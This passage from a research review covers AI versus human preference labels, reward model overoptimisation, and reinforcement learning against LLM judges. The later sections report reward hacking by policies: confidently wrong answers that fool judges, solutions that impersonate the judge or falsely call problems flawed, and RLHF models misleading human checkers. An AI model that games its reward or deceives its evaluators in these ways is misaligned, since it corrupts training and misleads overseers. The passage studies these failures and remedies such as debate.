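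Banerjee and colleagues tried mixing the two sources in splits from 95/5 to 99/1. In nearly every case the mixture did worse than the better source alone, and sometimes worse than both. With the mixtures, Llama's summaries won 52% to 56% of comparisons, compared with 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone. The closest to an exception was Qwen on helpfulness. At two of the splits, the better of two runs slightly beat the best human-only result, but the average of the two runs did not.

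The researchers suggest that mixing dilutes the better source, but that would put the mixture between the two sources, so it can't explain Llama's result. Even the 95/5 split kept 9,500 of the 10,000 human pairs, and adding synthetic pairs to them made the model worse. The mixed summaries were also oddly short, averaging 37 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 92 for synthetic data and 213 for human data. Perhaps the two styles of summary conflicted, but nobody has tested this. The test also slightly disadvantaged mixing, because each mixture was compared with the best result from several synthetic budgets. It covered only the simplest kind of mixing, with all pairs pooled and weighted equally.

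### Different answers as well as different labels

An experiment has to hold the answers fixed to isolate the effect of the label source. Here, the synthetic models learned from Tulu's answers, while the human-data models learned from the answers in the older datasets. That difference matters a great deal for DPO. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model's scores to sort answers to the same prompts into five quality levels, then paired them in different ways. On UltraFeedback prompts, improving the chosen answers from "low" to "best" raised a model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, from 25.8 to 36.5. When the best answers were always chosen and only the quality of the rejected answers varied, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5.

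Supervised fine-tuning makes the problem worse because it imitates the chosen answers directly. Even if Qwen-3-32B had picked its winners at random, the first stage of training would still have taught the base models to write like Tulu, which is already a competent assistant. Some of the synthetic data's early lead must come from this imitation. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that imitating a strong teacher could produce the gains credited to its feedback. The study lacks two runs that would show how much of the lead comes from imitation: one on Tulu's pairs with random labels, and one on the HelpSteer3 pairs with Qwen-3-32B's labels.

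The synthetic conversations also had a small advantage in format. Tulu's prompt included a sample conversation from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset as a guide to style and length, and the test prompts came from the same dataset. But this can't be the main explanation, because Anthropic's own human-labelled pairs shared that source and still did worse than HelpSteer3. Models trained on a third human dataset, with preferences inferred from Reddit votes, all scored below their untrained baselines. Human datasets therefore vary widely in quality, and choosing a different one could have moved the human curve a long way.

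The synthetic curve could also shift. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote all the answers and a 32-billion-parameter model judged them, both far weaker than the strongest models available in late 2026. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the plateau to the quality of the synthetic data, since adding more stopped helping long before the budget was spent. A better generator would probably raise the plateau, but it might also cost more per pair. The models being trained were also small, and the researchers used LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights.

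### An AI judge for AI-labelled training

An LLM judge picked the winners, so the models trained on synthetic labels may have scored well partly because the judge favours the same kinds of outputs as the AI that produced those labels. To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 50 of its comparisons on each task by hand.

| Who agreed | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 80% | 60% |
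| First person with the judge | 72% | 78% |
| Second person with the judge | 76% | 66% |

This is good evidence that the judge wasn't choosing at random or by a standard the two people didn't share at all. It is much weaker evidence that the judge agrees with people in general, because with only 50 comparisons each figure could easily be off by 12 points. Both people also co-wrote the study, and on summaries they agreed with each other only a little more often than chance.

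The figures also can't rule out that the judge favours models trained on one kind of data. On summaries, the judge disagreed with people on an average of 28% of comparisons. If, in 100 comparisons, it gave a synthetic-trained model 20 wins that people would have called losses and 8 losses that people would have called wins, the model's win rate would be 12 points too high. That is almost all of the 13-point gap between Llama's best synthetic and human results, yet the judge's overall agreement with people would still be 72%. Checking for this would require separate agreement rates for the two kinds of model or, better, people comparing the two models' summaries side by side.

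The summary results are a particular concern because the judge that made the training labels and the judge that scored the results had nearly the same instructions, with matching definitions of coverage, accuracy and coherence. The models trained on TL;DR learned from people who followed different instructions. (The *Constitutional AI* comparison had a similar flaw.) The scoring judge also had to mark down any response that was longer than the post or contained stray commentary. Banerjee and colleagues point out that the synthetic models wrote shorter answers, which is evidence against the usual bias towards length. But on summaries the instructions rewarded brevity, so the length difference could have helped the synthetic models. Brevity can't fully explain their advantage, because the mixed models wrote the shortest summaries and still lost to the synthetic ones.

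Direct favouritism between related models is less of a concern. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 to each write answers to 30,000 prompts, trained one copy of a small model on each set, and then used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 to judge the two copies. The bias score is the percentage by which a model's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two judges. For example, a model that wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other judge averages 50%, so its score is 20%. The measured score was 23.6%, but it fell to 5.2% when the teachers only labelled pairs for DPO, so judges seem to favour models trained on their answers much more than models trained on their labels. The effect also varied by pair of judges, and was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, the generator,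 the labeller and the final judge came from three different model families, which should keep this bias small.

Different families can still make the same mistakes, though. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs with known labels. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. This limits what a second judge can add. Banerjee and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3.8-27B and found that they agreed on 84% of helpfulness comparisons and 66% of summaries. Some of that agreement will be shared error. The second judge also comes from the same family as the model that made the training labels, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer make more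 similar errors.

The shapes of the curves are more reliable than their relative heights. A judge that consistently favored synthetic-style answers would raise the whole synthetic curve, but wouldn't make it flatten after a few hundred dollars. This bias would also make human data look worse than it is, so the two cases in which human data did better on helpfulness are probably real.

### Systematic errors in human labels

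Having people score the results would remove the AI judge's bias but add their own. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 answers and another group mark specific errors in them. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The workers were paying attention, since they caught more than 97% of the decoy answers, which were taken from a different prompt. But a bad first impression seems to have affected their other judgments, because they also marked those decoys as less factual, even though being off topic doesn't make an answer false.

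The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models answer either confidently or cautiously, and checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially when the answer sounded confident. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the cautious answers contained fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68 across all the answers. This correlation alone doesn't show that confidence caused the higher ratings, because good answers may sound more confident, but that less easily explains why the crowdworkers missed more errors in confident answers.

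Annotators' tendency to choose longer answers is another example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies that found it, and notes that LLM judges' length bias differs from people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that features like extra length were more common in the answers people chose than in those they rejected, and that preference models magnify the imbalance.

Some of these errors come from a lack of time, since $1.30 pays for about five minutes at $15 an hour. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. After the model had gone through RLHF, people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems, but the model had not become better at either task. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded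 Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), annotators rechecked 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled as factually consistent. A language model pointed out possible errors, and the annotators confirmed errors in 128 of the summaries. Human labels that catch such mistakes would take longer to make and cost more than $1.30 each, so the same budget would buy fewer of them.

Even judgements that need no fact-checking can be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores each person gave to the same or similar items. One annotator scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems a harm score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another. More labels would fix this inconsistency if it were random, but the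 less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful than the others did, by an average of 13 points out of 100, and removing them changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

It isn't clear that removing the inconsistent annotators improved the verdicts. An annotator who rates almost everything near 100 will look very consistent because their ratings barely vary, so the filtering may partly remove the lenient annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would produce a better reward model.

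## Optimising a policy against a proxy reward model: simulations with a known true reward

Every experiment so far relied on people or an LLM judge to decide whether a policy had improved. Both make systematic errors, so it is hard to tell when a policy has stopped improving and started exploiting its reward model. Researchers can avoid this problem in a simulation. They define one large reward model's score as the true reward and use that model instead of people to label the training data. They can then compute the true reward of any answer.

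### A gold model and its proxies

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early system trained on human feedback. A policy based on GPT-3 wrote pairs of answers to instructions, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs by marking whichever answer it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised the policy against one proxy at a time and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

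The simulations optimised against the proxy reward model with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n selection. Best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged. It has the policy write n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score, which represents the true reward, rose and later fell.

The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, this depends only on n:

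KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) derives the KL divergence from the original policy when the answer with the highest proxy score is chosen from n samples. If an answer scores higher than a share u of everything the policy might write, it beats the other n − 1 samples with probability u^(n−1), so selection multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. Since log u averages −1/n among them, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 5.9 for n = 1,000, and each further tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3.

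### The two formulas

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fitted the gold score when they wrote them in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constant α describes how fast the score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors then lower it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

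For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and the gain there is α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where the KL divergence is 6.25 and the gain is 1.25. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25 gives n of about 1,400.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
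| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, the first 16 answers give about four fifths of the best possible gain. Going past the peak lowers quality only slightly but takes much more computation. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1).

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the two methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. It also found that a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

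### Bigger reward models and more labels

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as proxy size increased. In the best-of-n example, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 would raise the peak gain from 1.25 to 1.67, and the peak would occur at about 180,000 answers instead of 1,400.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did barely better than guessing. Four passes over 2,000 labels didn't improve the gold score over one pass, whereas a single pass over 8,000 different labels improved it substantially. Extra passes might not have helped Banerjee and colleagues much either when $1,000 bought them only 769 human-labelled pairs, although their models were much stronger to begin with and learned through DPO.

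Two other results were less expected. The gold score rose less for a policy with 6 billion parameters than for one with 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to the reward improved the gold score no more than stopping training early did, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their training settings.

Random error alone would not normally make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution. Among answers that the proxy scores 2 points above average, the expected true advantage is

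2 × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, that is 1 point, half of what the proxy predicted, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall mainly to the policy moving away from the answers the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping. Random errors with a less well-behaved distribution could also produce a fall.

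### Ensembles of proxies

If proxies make different mistakes, combining several might reduce the effect of any one proxy's errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of their proxies had 44 million. They also repeated the test with 25% of the gold labels flipped, to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

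Each ensemble had five proxies trained on identical data with different random seeds. The researchers combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest of the five, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

score = mean − λ × variance

Suppose the five proxies score one answer 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.5, and all score a second answer 1.2. The first answer has the higher mean, 1.5, because one proxy has probably overrated it. Its lowest score is 0.9, and with λ = 0.5 its penalised score is about 1.0, so both cautious methods choose the second answer.

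With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation in either case, but the plain mean did with noisy labels.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation on their own and eliminated it when combined with a small KL penalty (a weight of 0.01). A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate it, which noticeably lowered the final score. The cautious methods' gains added to those from larger proxies and more labels, but increasing the ensemble beyond four or five members helped little.

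### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can only detect errors on which its members differ. Write the score that member i gives an answer as

score_i = true quality + b + e_i

where b is an error all the members share and e_i is member i's own. The variance across members depends only on the e_i, because b is the same for all of them. The mean and the minimum both still contain b in full. If five proxies have all learned to add 2 points for length, they agree perfectly about a padded answer, and the penalty for disagreement is zero.

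Members trained on the same labels are likely to share such errors. If an LLM labeller favours flattering answers, every member learns to score flattery highly. Coste and colleagues' proxies also started from the same pretrained model, so they generalised to new answers in similar ways. The random label flips in their experiments were an easier test than a biased labeller, because the flips contained no consistent error for all five members to learn. A jury of different judges would vary the labels themselves, though different judges can share errors too.

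Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models on human-labelled data. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. Yet when two reward models built on different pretrained models scored the same 16 answers, they ranked a different answer first more than half the time.

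Ensembles whose members were built from different pretrained models were the most robust. On summaries, best-of-n selection with such an ensemble beat the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and 85.3% for single reward models. A larger reward model was used to judge these comparisons.

Even the members of the mixed ensembles shared errors. About 8% of the helpful replies in the human-labelled data contained lists, whether preferred or rejected, but after reinforcement learning about half of the policy's replies did. Summaries doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred had been only slightly longer than those they rejected. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and omitted numbers, which leaves fewer facts to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggested that ensembles capture uncertainty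 about answers near the boundary between good and bad in their training data, but that far from this data, all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Simulated annotators and human ones

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) checked whether simulated labels reproduce the overoptimisation seen with human labels. They collected human labels on pairs of answers to 10,000 instructions, for about $3,000, and labelled the same data with language models. Their main simulation used 13 annotators, made from different OpenAI models and prompts, and flipped 25% of the labels at random. For comparison, they used a single GPT-4 prompt with no flips.

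The policy's win rate rose and then fell as optimisation continued, both with human labels and with labels from the 13 noisy annotators. It showed no downturn with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, even though that prompt agreed with people slightly more often than the pool of 13 did.

The main difference seemed to be variability. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one label disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 35% for people, 43% for the noisy pool, 26% for the pool without flips, and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. Overoptimisation was strongest with both varied annotators and random flips, but flips alone seemed enough to cause it.

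Random label errors average out only with enough labels. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random halves the margin between the better and worse answer, so a reward model needs roughly four times as many labels to learn the same thing. If the number of labels is fixed, random errors leave the reward model with more mistakes. Those mistakes stay the same throughout the policy's training, so the policy can exploit them.

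The missing downturn with GPT-4's labels is weaker evidence than it looks, because the GPT-4 prompt that produced the labels also judged the results. If the policy had learned a habit that GPT-4 rated highly and people didn't, its win rate would still have risen. When people judged the results, the policy trained on human labels won 55% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, the policy trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%, the starting policy won 44%, and the policy trained on the noisy pool's labels won 43%. Consistent AI labels therefore did improve the policy, but human labels improved it more, unlike in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

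### What later work has found about the curves

These experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, but researchers have kept the design and refined its conclusions. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proved that, for best-of-n and a bounded true reward, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. An imperfect proxy therefore doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. The true reward can also decline immediately, or decline and then recover, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

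A result from *Whether or Where?* (2026) helps explain why. If all the policy's possible answers are ranked by proxy score, best-of-n depends on the proxy only through the average true quality at each rank. The winner's average rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, is n/(n + 1), so choosing from 9 answers tests the proxy around the 90th percentile, and choosing from 999 tests it around the 99.9th. The true score starts to fall as n grows if quality drops among the answers the proxy scores highest. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs barely measures how well it scores those answers, which may be one reason why accuracy predicted policy quality so poorly in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

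In practice, a developer may not be able to find the turning point for a particular prompt (*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, 2025).

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. They proved, in a simplified model, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

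where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Beyond a K of about log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

In tests of the dependence on M, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain followed √log M closely, though log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted far worse. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

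This matters for cheap labels because their main advantage is that more of them can be collected. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 1,000 labels to 100,000 would raise it by only about 29%. Labels that are a hundred times cheaper might therefore not make up for a moderate loss in quality. The result also assumes that the labels have no systematic error.

Developers can also collect new labels as the policy changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a gold model and found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

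*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) replaced the usual proxies with language models trained to pick the better of two stories. Some reasoned before answering and others only answered. A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit votes, supplied their labels. The reasoning proxies agreed with the gold model more often at every size, but policies trained against the answer-only proxies reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight settings. The two kinds of proxy were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the difference.

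Even within one training run, a more accurate proxy could train a worse policy. A reasoning proxy saved partway through, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. With reasoning proxies, the largest policy peaked after about 130 training steps, compared with 320 for the next largest. Gao and colleagues found no such effect of policy size, but they measured the peak by KL divergence, not steps.

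### What a gold model can't show about people

A simulation measures the gap between a proxy and the model that labelled its data, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues named this omission as their main limitation. For cheap labels, the second gap may be larger. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that training on AI feedback targets another model's approximation of human values. If that model scores padded answers higher and also supplies the true reward in the simulation, padding counts as a true improvement, however much of it the policy adds.

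The gold model can also be wrong about unusual answers. One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 candidates, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes damaging passing vehicles, which got a gold score of 0.55. Because the simulation treats the gold score as the true reward, it counts the pothole answer as better than the correct one.

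Gold models and proxies often come from the same model family, so they may make the same errors, and the simulation may then understate overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this when they evaluated the same policies with PaLM 2 and with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies. The reward model's scores showed less decline than those from PaLM 2, which had not been trained on that data.

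Raychev and colleagues asked a second, larger model to compare the best stories from their two kinds of policy. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 cases, too few to confirm the gold model's ranking. The second model also came from the same family as the gold model, and no people judged the stories. In one setting, when the answer-only policy's gold rating was at its peak, 94% of its stories began with the same line.

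## Reinforcement learning against LLM judges: how far errors are exploited, and which come first

Mathematics problems have known answers, so they allow a stricter test than a gold model does. Researchers can train a policy on rewards from an LLM judge that cannot see the answer key, then use the key to check whether the policy has improved. Most of the experiments below use the judge's verdict directly as the reward, without a separate reward model.

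### More accepted answers, but no more right ones

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Wang first fine-tuned both on 2,000 worked solutions, after which they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. The judges were ordinary chat models, kept frozen. Each read a problem and a proposed solution, then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No". Wang used GRPO without a KL penalty, for 150 to 250 steps of 64 answers each.

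The table compares the share of held-out answers each judge accepted with the share that were right, before training and after 150 steps. An answer counts as accepted if its score clears a threshold, which Wang fixed for each pairing before training at the level where the judge accepted 80% of right answers.

| Judge | 0.5B policy: accepted | 0.5B policy: right | 1.5B policy: accepted | 1.5B policy: right |
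|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | not run | not run |
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | not run | not run |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | not run | not run |

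Acceptance rose in every row, and accuracy stayed flat or fell. No pairing's average accuracy rose by more than 4 points at any time during training, which is about one standard error on 200 problems. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, the true score rose before it fell, so stopping early would have kept a real gain, but here there was no detectable gain to keep.

Flat accuracy could also mean that the training recipe was too weak to teach anything. To check, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. On 500 held-out problems, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' rewards had kept it from improving. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which is within error of zero, so its failure to improve under a judge can't be attributed to the judge. But its declines to 9% and 2% can be attributed to the judges' rewards, since it never fell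 that low when the answer key supplied the reward.

Accuracy rose more in the training logs than on the held-out test. During training, a policy samples its answers at random according to their probabilities, and the accuracy of these samples rose in 11 of the 12 pairings Wang ran. On the held-out test, the policy instead picked the most likely next word every time, which from the start gave much better answers than random sampling. Wang compared the two methods at step 50 in four of the rising pairings. For the 1.5B policy under the 3B judge, sampled accuracy had risen from 51% to 74%, but accuracy with the most likely words had risen by only 3.5 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Training had mostly made the policy give its most likely answers more consistently, which a developer watching only the logs would have mistaken for learning.

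### Fluent mistakes

In one GSM8K problem, the task is to find how many pictures three people draw in total. Randy draws 5, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. At step 57, the 1.5B policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge scored the solution 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

This mistake is typical. It is fluent and confident, with no obvious trick. Of 220 accepted answers that Wang classified, 127 had the wrong plan, such as a missing step, 54 had an arithmetic slip, and 28 misread a number in the problem. In almost every pairing, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than the ones it rejected, so a bias towards length can't explain the result. A judge that has to reply in one word has little room to redo the calculation, and probably relies on how the solution reads.

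Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had earlier found a similar pattern when a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged its own GSM8K answers and trained on its verdicts with DPO. Acceptance rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the policy answer without its usual reasoning. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can be at most 1 − accuracy, even if the judge accepts every answer, so a policy that is right 84% of the time can have a gap of at most 16 points. When Zhou let the model reason normally, its accuracy was about that high and the gap was only 9 points. The limit rises if accuracy falls during training, as it did sharply under Wang's weakest judges. With the 1.5B judge, the 0.5B policy ended with 100% acceptance and 9% accuracy, a gap of 91 points, although its starting accuracy allowed at most 67.

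Using more judges didn't solve the problem. Zhou showed the policy's wrong answers to judges from three model families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. After training, the judges still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% over three runs. Training directly against the three-judge panel made the problem worse. But errors didn't always transfer between judges. Wang found that errors learned against his 1.5B judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, while errors learned against the 3B and 7B judges partly fooled it. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy, acceptance became inflated in only three of five runs.

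### The judge's skill, or its lead over the policy

The 7B Qwen judge held up far better than the others. One of two competing explanations for differences like this is the capability gap between the judge and the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy".

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight similarly, giving the overseer and the system it oversees Elo ratings like those of chess players. It also studies chains in which each trusted model oversees the next stronger one. With a gap of 400 rating points, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in a debate game and 9.4% in a war game. These estimates are for games between models and don't measure what happens when a policy trains against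 its overseer.

The other account is that only the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones matters. Wang measured this ability by the AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. He defined the gap as

gap = log(AUC / (1 − AUC)) − log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

where accuracy is the policy's. A large gap in this sense means that the judge is far ahead, so the gap account predicts that exploitation will be slow.

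To measure exploitation, Wang calculated how much of the possible increase in the false-positive rate had occurred:

fooled fraction = (FP now − FP at the start) / (1 − FP at the start)

The 3B judge accepted 26.5% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers at the start and about 86% later. The rate rose 59.5 points out of a possible 73.5, which gives a fooled fraction of 0.81. The gap account and the judge account predict different results in two comparisons that were picked before any experiments with the 3B judge were run.

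| Pairing | Gap | Judge's AUC | Steps until half fooled | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 2.40 | 0.84 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 1.49 | 0.87 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 0.74 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 0.99 | 0.81 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was fooled sooner and to a greater extent. The 3B judge was half fooled after 26 steps, and the 7B judge after 90 steps against a stronger policy. This contradicts the gap account, at least for judges that are as strong as the policy or stronger.

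The full set of 12 pairings gives a less clear answer. The final fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap (−0.80 to 0.34). This only weakly favors the judge explanation, because the interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero. For the speed of exploitation, neither correlation was clearly different from zero. Wang's design also makes the two explanations hard to separate, because the gap is the judge's AUC on a log-odds scale minus a number for the policy, and with two policies that number takes only two values. The pairings also share judges and policies, so they amount to fewer than 12 independent observations.

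Keeping the judge fixed and changing the policy also tests the gap account, which predicts that a larger policy will exploit the judge sooner because the judge's lead over it is smaller. Under the 3B judge, the larger policy took longer to reach a fooled fraction of 0.3, about 23 steps compared with 17 for the smaller policy. Under the 7B judge, the two policies took about equally long to reach 0.3, but the larger one reached 0.5 much sooner. Neither account predicts these mixed results.

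Only one pairing had a judge smaller than its policy, the case that Kenton and colleagues worry about most. It paired a 0.6B Qwen3 judge with a 1.5B policy. The judge's fooled fraction reached 0.98, but a 1.5B judge had already reached 0.97 with the same policy, which left almost no room for a worse result. Exploitation didn't start any sooner. However, the small judge was hardly weaker than the policy at the task itself, solving 58.5% of the problems compared with the policy's 61%.

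Size isn't a reliable measure of a judge's skill across model families. Within each family the larger judge was fooled less, but with the same policy, the fooled fraction for judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

Kenton and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish between the two accounts. When they weakened their judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the policy exploited it faster. Both accounts predict this, because weakening the judge while keeping the policy fixed lowers both the judge's skill and its lead over the policy. A clean test would need several policies much stronger than their judges, including judges of equal skill paired with policies of different strengths.

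### Giving the judge a critic

Kenton and colleagues were mainly interested in a remedy. Their policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could reason before giving its verdict. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them, and the policy started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge.

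In the ordinary setup, the policy wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. Accuracy rose at first and then declined while the reward kept climbing. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained commentary impersonating the judge or another participant. Other solutions declared the problem flawed or used an authoritative tone. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

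The remedy was debate, in which the same model, given a different prompt, wrote a critique of the policy's solution, and the judge read both before voting. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training updated the model in both roles.

Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost by using a judge, or 45%. The paper reports a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but this is overconfident, according to the paper, because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. It is more useful that accuracy with debate stayed near its peak instead of declining, because on tasks without an answer key a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

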